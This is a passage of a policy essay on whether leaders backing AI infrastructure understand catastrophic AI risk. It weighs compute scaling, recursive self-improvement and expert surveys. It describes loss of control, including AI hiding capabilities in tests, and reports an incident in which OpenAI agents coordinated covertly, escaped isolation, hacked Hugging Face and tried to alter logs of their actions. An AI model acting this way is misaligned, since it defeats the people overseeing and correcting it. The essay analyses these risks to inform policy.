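# Whether political leaders are adequately informed about catastrophic AI risk when they back AI infrastructure

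## The decisions, the risk and what adequate information means

An AI build-out is the construction of data centres, power supply and chip capacity for training and running artificial intelligence systems. Since 2025 political leaders in Britain, the European Union and the United States have backed build-outs with public money, permits and agreements with companies, mostly in the hope of growth, better public services and an advantage over rival countries. Meanwhile, many AI researchers, and the heads of some of the companies that will use the data centres, have warned that the most capable systems could cause a catastrophe. Other researchers think the warning is overblown. Whether leaders knew of the warning and the disagreement when they made their decisions has to be established separately for each leader and decision. Judging whether they were adequately informed also requires knowing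 what leaders actually decide, how a data centre could contribute to a catastrophe, and how much a leader has to know to count as informed.

### What a head of government decides

Private companies own most data centres and choose what runs in them, but governments decide how quickly and cheaply those companies can build. A large data centre needs a site, planning consent and a connection to the electricity grid, which can take years where the grid is short of capacity. Ministers can take a planning decision away from a local council, move AI projects up the queue for power, or offer public land. These steps cost the treasury little, and officials can treat them as ordinary energy or planning matters without involving anyone who works on AI safety.

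Public money is easier to see. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* lists a British commitment of £1bn to AI infrastructure and InvestAI, a European Commission plan to mobilise €200bn, part of it for four "gigafactories" that would train complex models. Governments also sign deals with AI developers. The Pentagon has offered AI companies contracts of $200m, and the British government has a deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a memorandum of understanding with its rival Anthropic. In September 2025 Britain and the United States agreed another memorandum, which promotes exports of chips, data centres and models and commits the two countries' AI testing bodies to work together. A single document can therefore cover both building AI infrastructure and safety work.

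The United States largely decides, through its export rules, which countries may buy the leading AI chips, because American companies design them. Those rules are still unsettled. After the 2026 elections, Wiblin expected in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that both parties would supply votes to restore and strengthen controls on sales to China.

Besides choosing to build or not to build, leaders can usually give conditional backing, which is support that depends on safety requirements such as independent testing, incident reporting or a power to shut systems down. Information about catastrophic risk probably matters most when they decide whether to attach such conditions to their backing.

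### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, through misuse or the systems' own behaviour. It mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

One kind of catastrophic risk is misuse, such as someone using an AI system to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier AI and advises ministers, has tracked the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete alone. That length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Defenders can use the same tools and may keep pace in computer security, but they may not in biology. Chan, Winter and colleagues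 (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and inject a vaccine.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate distinguished passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, people stop exercising real oversight because the systems' decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, or because competitors who skip the checks get ahead. In the active form, the systems themselves undermine oversight, for instance by hiding their capabilities during tests. They might do this because somebody designed them to, or because of misalignment, where a system's behaviour conflicts with its developers' intentions. During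 questions in the House of Lords, a peer quoted to a minister AISI's description of the worst case as "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*.

Experts still disagree about how likely any of this is. The UK government's 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* acknowledged that some experts thought the risks were overstated. The Library's researchers reported agreement that the systems of the time could not undermine human control, but disagreement about when, if ever, later systems would.

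### How compute enters the argument

Building AI infrastructure adds compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. The argument that more compute could lead to catastrophe has several steps, and the evidence is much better for the early steps than for the late ones.

Developers who train a model on more compute generally get a more capable model. The model's errors at predicting text fall by a predictable amount as compute and data grow, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related the scores of 809 language models on a broad knowledge test to each model's training compute, release period and developer. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The best model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while better methods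 shared across the industry had the same effect as increasing compute only about 7.5-fold.

The study's data stop in March 2025, and a knowledge test does not measure danger. The study also found that, among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. So a capability that only a giant data centre can produce today may be possible in a small one a few years later, and a limit on compute would delay it more than prevent it.

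Once AI systems are built, they can be run to do AI research, and they already do a good deal of it. Chan and colleagues, a group that includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, cite Anthropic's figures that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026 and that by August they were completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues calculate that if systems reached the level of expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's existing compute could sustain the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands the companies employ.

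Those automated researchers would then help to build better successors, which would do the research faster still. This process, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement, is called recursive self-improvement. Whether it speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, which economists write as *r*. This quantity compares the growth in effective research labour with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The pace of progress falls if *r* is below 1, holds steady at 1 and rises above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half, so a year's advance at today's pace would take about five weeks.

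Those conditions are very uncertain, but there is already some sign of the acceleration. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data under contract and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as in 2025, largely because of help from AI, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

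A lack of compute could prevent an acceleration through software alone, because researchers need compute for experiments. On the limited data available, such an acceleration is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. For a head of government, the answer may matter more than the exact value of *r*. If compute for experiments is the bottleneck, new data centres would relieve it, and conditions on those data centres would have a real effect. If it is not, the chips already installed may be enough, and refusing one more data centre would change little.

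The remaining steps lead from fast progress to disaster. As people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice faults. Developers have no reliable way of using AI to oversee AI, and a misaligned system could pass its faults on to its successors. Chan and colleagues think such systems might eventually operate outside their owners' computers in networks that are hard to contain, with human extinction as the extreme outcome. These steps have the least evidence behind them, and Chan and colleagues give reasons to doubt them. AI may become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would leave time to respond. Laboratory experiments and supply chains would still cause delays. AI could also speed up safety research.

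Leaders who spoke about the risk in late 2026 did so after a run of incidents, chiefly the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July. It had given hacking exercises to roughly 1,200 of its own AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks unaided), which were meant to work in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI later conceded that it had missed several earlier signs of models escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had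 asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted, so the account of the preceding weeks is the company's own. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed that their models had also broken into outside organisations during security tests, and in September OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over unauthorised behaviour. In November a cyberattack knocked out services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported the prime minister's statement that AI tools had enabled the attack, though the authorities had not identified the attackers. None of these incidents came near a catastrophe, and because the developers had asked the systems to hack something in the test cases, those cases are better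 evidence that containment fails than that AI systems are hostile.

### The case for building anyway

A leader can accept most of this argument and still want the data centres, most commonly because other countries would build anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in an essay that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety. He also wrote that halting AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months.

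The argument that others would build anyway is weaker for the United States than for Britain. If Britain turns a data centre away, the company can build it elsewhere and train the same model. The United States has most of the leading developers and can restrict the supply of chips, so its choices have more effect. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors in comments that leaked in July 2026 that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model, could get 16,000, and expected the shortage to last at least three years. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* took this as proof that US export controls work. But the same article mentions Kimi K3, a Chinese model good enough to alarm Washington. A White House official said it used American chips that had been smuggled into China or rented remotely in Thailand. Controls also give China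 a reason to build up its own chip industry. US restrictions would therefore perhaps delay other developers rather than stop them, and it is uncertain by how much.

Data centres also run chatbots, translation, medical software and office tools, and most capacity is supposedly for uses like these. The British government uses AI to transcribe meetings and sort responses to public consultations, and no one expects a catastrophe from that. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose measures against the risks of automated AI research, but they list broad bans on new data centres among the poorly reasoned policies they hope to avoid. They would rather set thresholds for dangerous research and push any company that crosses one to move resources into safer work or into spreading existing AI more widely.

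It would help leaders to know how much compute goes to ordinary use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a finding by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. That finding covers one company in one year, and the split may well have shifted as OpenAI gained customers. The larger difficulty is that owners can reassign many of the chips. A data centre that opens to serve office software could later run automated researchers, and a planning consent based on the first use would not stop the second. Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report how they divide spending between human staff, experiments and AI research labour. Without such reports, a leader has to take the "ordinary use" claim largely on trust.

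Supporters of domestic compute also say that it helps safety. In 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, helped set up Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, and planned to use it for safety research that smaller machines couldn't handle. A country with its own compute can set terms for the companies that operate there, which might give it leverage, and it might also gain a place in negotiations from which it would otherwise be excluded.

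The argument about safety research is sound, but it supports public computing for researchers more than private data centres for developers. The leverage looks weaker on the evidence of September 2026. Anthropic gave AISI no access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Neither company had confirmed this, and AISI did get to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But if the report is right, Britain's access depended on the US government's permission, whatever land and power Britain had offered.

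### Four tests of adequate information

Both the argument and the replies to it have informed defenders, so a leader can know the subject well and agree with either side. A leader was adequately informed if, before the decision, someone had told them about the risk and how experts disagree about it, and they could state both correctly.

A government can hold information about a risk that its leader has never been told. British officials published a paper on frontier AI risks in 2023, but that does not show that the prime minister in 2025 had read it or heard a summary. A letter, a meeting or a briefing note with the leader's name on it is much better evidence that the leader was told.

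Being told of the disagreement means hearing the range of expert views on how likely catastrophe is, how soon it could come and what would reduce it, including the view that the risk is overstated. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A leader who had heard only Hubinger's view, or only a chief executive's assurance that the talk of extinction is hype, would not meet this standard.

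Understanding is harder to observe from outside. Public statements offer some evidence, although staff write many of them. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had concluded in a letter to him that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them. He included the institute's qualification that this remained "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which the Prime Minister's Office published the same day, quotes him as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", without any qualification. Someone who read only the press notice would judge his grasp of the uncertainty differently.

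Otherwise adequate information can still arrive too late. Britain had announced its £1bn for AI infrastructure more than a year before that letter, so the letter cannot have informed the announcement. It could still inform later decisions, because a build-out requires many successive permits, contracts and budgets.

A decision to build therefore does not by itself show ignorance. Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, wrote in February 2025 that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that their full extent was unknown, and in the same passage assumed that the country would deploy AI across its economy and infrastructure. Amodei builds the systems he warns about. Donald Trump's statement that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president shows his conclusion but not what he had been told before reaching it. Blocking a data centre does not show that a leader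 is informed either, since the leader might object to its water use or effect on electricity bills without ever having heard of loss of control.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a government is about to approve a build-out and can attach safety conditions at a total cost of £1bn. A catastrophe would cost £10 trillion. The conditions would cut the probability of catastrophe by a relative 1%, for example from 10% to 9.9%.

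The expected benefit of the conditions is the probability of catastrophe, times 1%, times £10 trillion, or £100bn times the probability. The conditions pay for themselves if this exceeds £1bn, which requires a probability above 1%.

| Adviser's probability of catastrophe | Expected benefit of the conditions | Net result after the £1bn cost | Net result if others build anyway and the conditions change nothing |
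|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £100m | loss of £900m | loss of £1bn |
| 1% | £1bn | break-even | loss of £1bn |
| 10% | £10bn | gain of £9bn | loss of £1bn |

Advisers who put the risk at 0.1% and at 10% therefore support opposite decisions, and a leader who meets only one of them will probably follow that adviser without knowing there was a case for the other decision. Hearing both can change the decision even if the leader finds the low estimate far more convincing. If the leader gives the high estimate only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the combined probability is 1.09%, which is just enough to justify the conditions.

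How much the conditions reduce the risk matters as much as the probability of catastrophe. If they cut the risk by only 0.1% of its value, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%. If they don't cut it at all, because other countries would build the same systems without conditions, they lose £1bn whichever adviser is right. The probability then no longer matters to this choice, though it would still matter to whether to seek an agreement with those countries. A leader in that position could know every expert estimate, believe the highest, and still approve the build-out without conditions. To change the decision, a briefing would have to address whether the other countries really would build the systems anyway.

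## What experts and politicians say in surveys

The worked example used invented estimates, but real estimates differ at least as much. Two recent surveys cover most of the range. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed people who publish AI research, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed a standing panel of experts and forecasters. The surveys defined catastrophe differently, and much of the confusion about "what experts think" comes from quoting one survey's numbers as though they were based on the other's definition.

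### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts has polled AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts had 1,580 respondents.

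The most quoted question, which sets no deadline, asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less.

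A median does not show how widely answers are spread. If five advisers give 9%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 11%, and another five give 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 60%, both groups have a median of 10%, but the second has a mean of about 19% and includes people who would give a prime minister opposite advice. The AI Impacts respondents resemble the second group much more than the first. In the worked example, where safety conditions were worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe was above 1%, roughly a quarter of these respondents would be at or below that threshold.

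A leader who gives every researcher equal weight and wants to minimise expected losses should use the mean, which is nearly twice the median because the high answers pull it up. Someone who thinks the highest answers are careless has a reason to prefer the median, but a briefing should state that judgement about the respondents.

About three-quarters of respondents put the chance at 1% or more, and 72% wanted more research on AI safety, so Hanania goes too far when he concludes from the quartiles that the field cannot agree on anything. A reader commenting on his essay objected that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction should lead to much the same policy, because either is worth cutting by orders of magnitude. This is right if governments know how to cut the risk cheaply. If the available measures are expensive or might not work, whether they are worth taking can depend on whether the risk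 is 2% or 17%.

Staff who ask a chatbot for the expert view may never learn that experts disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers varied much less than those of human researchers. A minister's aide could copy the 10% into a briefing note and report the median correctly but leave out the range of researchers' answers.

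### How wording and response rates move the answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the previous round of the AI Impacts survey, which gathered predictions from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The 1,321 people who answered the extinction question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In little more than a year, the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose by about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10% in one step, and it would be true but rather misleading to say that researchers' estimate of extinction risk had doubled.

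AI Impacts randomly gives respondents different versions of a question to guard against wording effects. One version of the extinction question covers only the next hundred years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, all three versions produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023, so the result does not depend on one particular wording.

The survey's answers about dates are much less reliable. The researchers' combined answer was 2042 when they were asked when there would be an even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. It was 2098 when they were asked when every occupation could be automated. These sound like nearly the same event, and the people who ran the survey don't know why the answers are 56 years apart. An official briefing a minister in 2026 could say it was 16 years away or 72, depending on which date the official chose.

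It also matters whether a survey brings up extinction. Portfolio mentions another survey, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers were asked an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. When AI Impacts respondents considered scenarios for the next 30 years, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread and about 70% about dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. A person can think extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more often about deepfakes. But a leader who heard only the 3% figure would probably think researchers had dismissed the risk.

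Nine in ten of the people invited did not reply. If all of them would have answered below 10%, only about 5% of those invited would answer 10% or higher, compared with 51% of respondents. If all of them would have answered 10% or higher, the share would be about 95%. Neither extreme is believable, but it isn't clear whether 51% is too high or too low. Worried researchers may be more willing to fill in a survey about AI's future. However, the survey paper suggests that the sample under-represents staff of the frontier companies, which publish less and less at the venues it was drawn from, and several of the most alarmed people work at those companies. Grace and colleagues did check for participation bias in the 2023 round.

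Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public Harvard University event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to an adapted form of the same question before the event began. Part of the gap between this figure and the researchers' 2023 answers may come from differences in how the question was asked. The organisers added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development, offered ranges to choose from, and asked more than two years later. Even so, people who chose to attend an event are a poor guide to wider opinion, and the same caution applies to a minister's roundtable.

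### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events, in successive waves. In the ninth wave, described in its paper *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population (about 800 million people), first from any source and then directly caused by AI.

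Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report on a Bloomberg article, gives the survey answers from late spring 2026. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%.

A third survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), used a far lower threshold, under which an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100bn. In late 2025, 272 international experts rated 24 AI risks in a three-round Delphi study. They judged that 18 of the 24 each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual.

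| Who answered | What counted | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| Its superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Median 0.1% / 0.88% / 2.4% |
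| Delphi experts, late 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or $100bn in losses | 2030 | More than 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

An adviser could truthfully tell a prime minister that experts see a more than 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030, or that they see a 0.3% chance. Much of the gap comes from the $100bn cost threshold, which a bad enough cyberattack or financial failure could cross without killing anybody. Extinction is a much stronger claim than either of these. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived, and that people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees.

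The difference between the first two rows is therefore odd. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity should be more likely than one that kills everyone, yet the panel's experts gave it half the probability that the AI Impacts respondents gave to extinction or disempowerment. The AI Impacts question has no deadline and includes permanent loss of control without mass death, which might explain some of the difference. The rest may be real disagreement between people who publish AI research and people who agree to make regular forecasts.

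The panel's experts also disagree with one another. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts on all questions came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from differences between experts. More research may reduce the experts' own uncertainty, but a leader who consults a single expert will not see how much experts differ.

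An earlier Forecasting Research Institute project suggests that argument does not quickly resolve disagreement about AI risk. The institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the risk and had them work through it. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that afterwards the worried group, all specialists in the subject, put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second.

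Forecasters on the 2026 panel with high and low estimates agreed that the risk would be considerably lower if AI capabilities grew slowly enough for society to adapt. When the institute told them to assume rapid progress, both groups' estimates roughly doubled. Those with low estimates tended to think that any mass deaths would result from human decisions, with AI in a supporting role.

So the estimates depend partly on what governments do. Another reader of Hanania's essay pointed out that some of the optimists may expect governments to restrict dangerous AI, in which case their low estimates are not an argument against restricting it. The Delphi experts rated the risks separately with practical safeguards in place, and the number they put above 10% fell from 18 to five. A leader who hears "2%" should therefore ask whether the person giving that estimate assumes governments will act.

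Even a well-designed forecast can be misreported in a summary. In a question about the state of AI in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that progress most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its report after a critic objected. Officials summarising forecasts in a two-page ministerial brief could make the same kind of mistake.

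### Progress has outrun the forecasts

In successive AI Impacts surveys, researchers have given earlier dates for when they expect machines to outperform people at every task. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Forecasters who weigh the evidence well should move their dates later about as often as earlier, because they have already allowed for the news they expect. Three moves in a row towards an earlier date, one of them by 12 years in a single year, suggest that researchers repeatedly underestimated progress.

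Other forecasts show a similar lag. Murphy and colleagues reported that their median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that by September 2026 people were already using AI to answer mathematical problems that had stood unsolved for decades. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an August 2025 forecast in which experts and superforecasters gave only an 8–20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (processing capacity adjusted for better methods) would triple by 2029. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in 2025. That estimate used a different measure and falls short of a tripling, but it came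 with more than two years left in the forecast period.

The forecasters could still be right about catastrophe. A superforecaster could reply that AI advanced faster than expected and no mass deaths followed, which is some evidence that capability and danger are different things. But going by the panel's own answers, if the institute's experts have underestimated the pace and the "rapid" case proves true, their figure for 2100 would rise from 5% to about 10%.

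Both surveys also predate the summer's incidents. AI Impacts collected its answers 19 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the institute's panel answered in the spring before the break-in. In a smaller poll afterwards, the technology news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% somewhat plausible, and 7.8% not at all plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect to be fairly or very good.

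Nearly four in ten respondents wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) appears to describe the same poll and reports that more than half wanted development slowed or stopped. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. Opinion may have moved towards caution since then, but the newer poll can't establish this because it had 103 respondents and asked a different question.

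### Named researchers, side by side

The public argument in September 2026 was mostly about individuals. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. His post drew 24 million views within days (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). He gave no probability, but described the beliefs of his colleagues, including senior people who, he said, soften their language for the press and express fear in private. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but several of those colleagues then stated their own views publicly.

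One of them, Evan Hubinger, estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. That is at least five times the institute's median expert figure for 2050, which covers a much longer period and a far less severe outcome. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that he also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", which much of the coverage left out. He is worried about superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people, and said Anthropic did not yet have a safety plan for it. His warning therefore gives a head of government little reason to switch off today's chatbots, but a much better reason to set conditions on the data centres that would train their successors.

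Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the kind of AI now in use, told the BBC that a 10% risk of catastrophe within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canadian MPs in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". Paul Christiano, a long-standing safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, won't give a percentage, but argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

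In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor unaided. A leader could check this forecast. It is about AI capability and could easily be confused with an estimate of the risk of death. A person could accept Clark's 60% and still think catastrophe unlikely.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, has since published interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss. It also reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that the sample is not representative, because it recruited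 people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are over-represented.

Sceptics of high AI risk estimates give different reasons for their doubts. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University answered 60–80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group refused to give an estimate, saying nobody knows enough to make one. Their refusal belongs in a briefing because it is neither reassurance nor alarm, and a table of percentages would omit it. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026), a critic who has built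 and researched AI, attributes such warnings to beliefs and habits of mind that pervade the technology industry.

Some critics suspect that AI companies' warnings of catastrophe are marketing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in a listing that could value it at $2tn, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, and a company that claims its product could end the world is also claiming that it is very powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told her Palisade interviewer that people were right to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. But marketing is a poor explanation for some of the evidence. Coxon gave up his job to make his warning, and the AI Impacts sample, with its median of 10%, underrepresents employees of frontier companies.

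### Politicians against the experts

A survey can show whether legislators and officials are informed only if its questions test knowledge rather than opinion. Asking a member of parliament for the probability of catastrophe measures opinion. An MP who answers 1% may have read every estimate and agreed with the superforecasters, or may never have thought about it. A better question is what share of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or higher. The answer is about half, and an MP can get it right whatever they believe about the risk. Asking for the strongest reason on each side would test more of what an MP knows.

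Comparing politicians with experts also requires asking both about the same outcome and the same deadline. An official who rates "AI risk" as serious may be thinking of deepfakes or job losses, as many of the researchers were. Politicians who reply to a questionnaire about AI are also likely to be those already interested in it, so the Harvard problem applies here too, with a smaller group.

Politicians also hear from voters, who are more pessimistic than experts about AI's effects but expect less progress. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. The public members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected less progress than its experts did in 71% of forecasts.

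US voters are also ready to support strong measures on AI. Data for Progress, a polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules and would ban superintelligence. The poll found 68% in favour and 25% against, with 63% support among Republicans. A politician can learn from this result that backing the bill would be popular, but not how likely a catastrophe is. Someone could support a pause because of jobs or electricity prices without having heard of the risk of losing control of AI.

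Statements made in office are weaker evidence than a good survey, but they can be compared with the same range. On 9 September 2026, the day of Hubinger's post, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Andy Burnham in the House of Commons about the report that Anthropic had withheld its model from AISI. Burnham agreed that AI "poses risks to our national security" and said that it could also help to keep the country safer. His answer fits misuse by criminals or hostile states, but it doesn't mention systems acting against human wishes, which was Hubinger's subject. Replies at Prime Minister's Questions are short, however, and Burnham may have known more than he said. He also said that he had given his AI safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, and that this had "lifted the level of the conversation" in government.

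Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, came closer to describing the disagreement when he wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to ask for a treaty on superintelligence. He said that the debate ran from "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype". He described both extremes correctly, but half of the AI Impacts respondents gave answers between 1% and 25%, so they neither expect the end of humanity nor dismiss the risk as hype.

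## What investment documents say about catastrophic risk

A national investment plan takes months to write and sets out why a government wants to spend money and clear land. Omitting catastrophic risk from a plan may therefore mean more than omitting it from an answer in Parliament, which a minister has only a few seconds to give. It is worth checking whether each plan names the risk, cites evidence about it, and makes support depend on safety requirements.

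### Britain's plan

The main document behind Britain's build-out is the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Peter Kyle, the department's secretary of state, commissioned it from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who then became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities. Clifford's 50 recommendations include a twentyfold expansion of public compute by 2030, "AI Growth Zones" where data centres get faster planning approval and power, and a new unit to secure Britain a stake in frontier AI.

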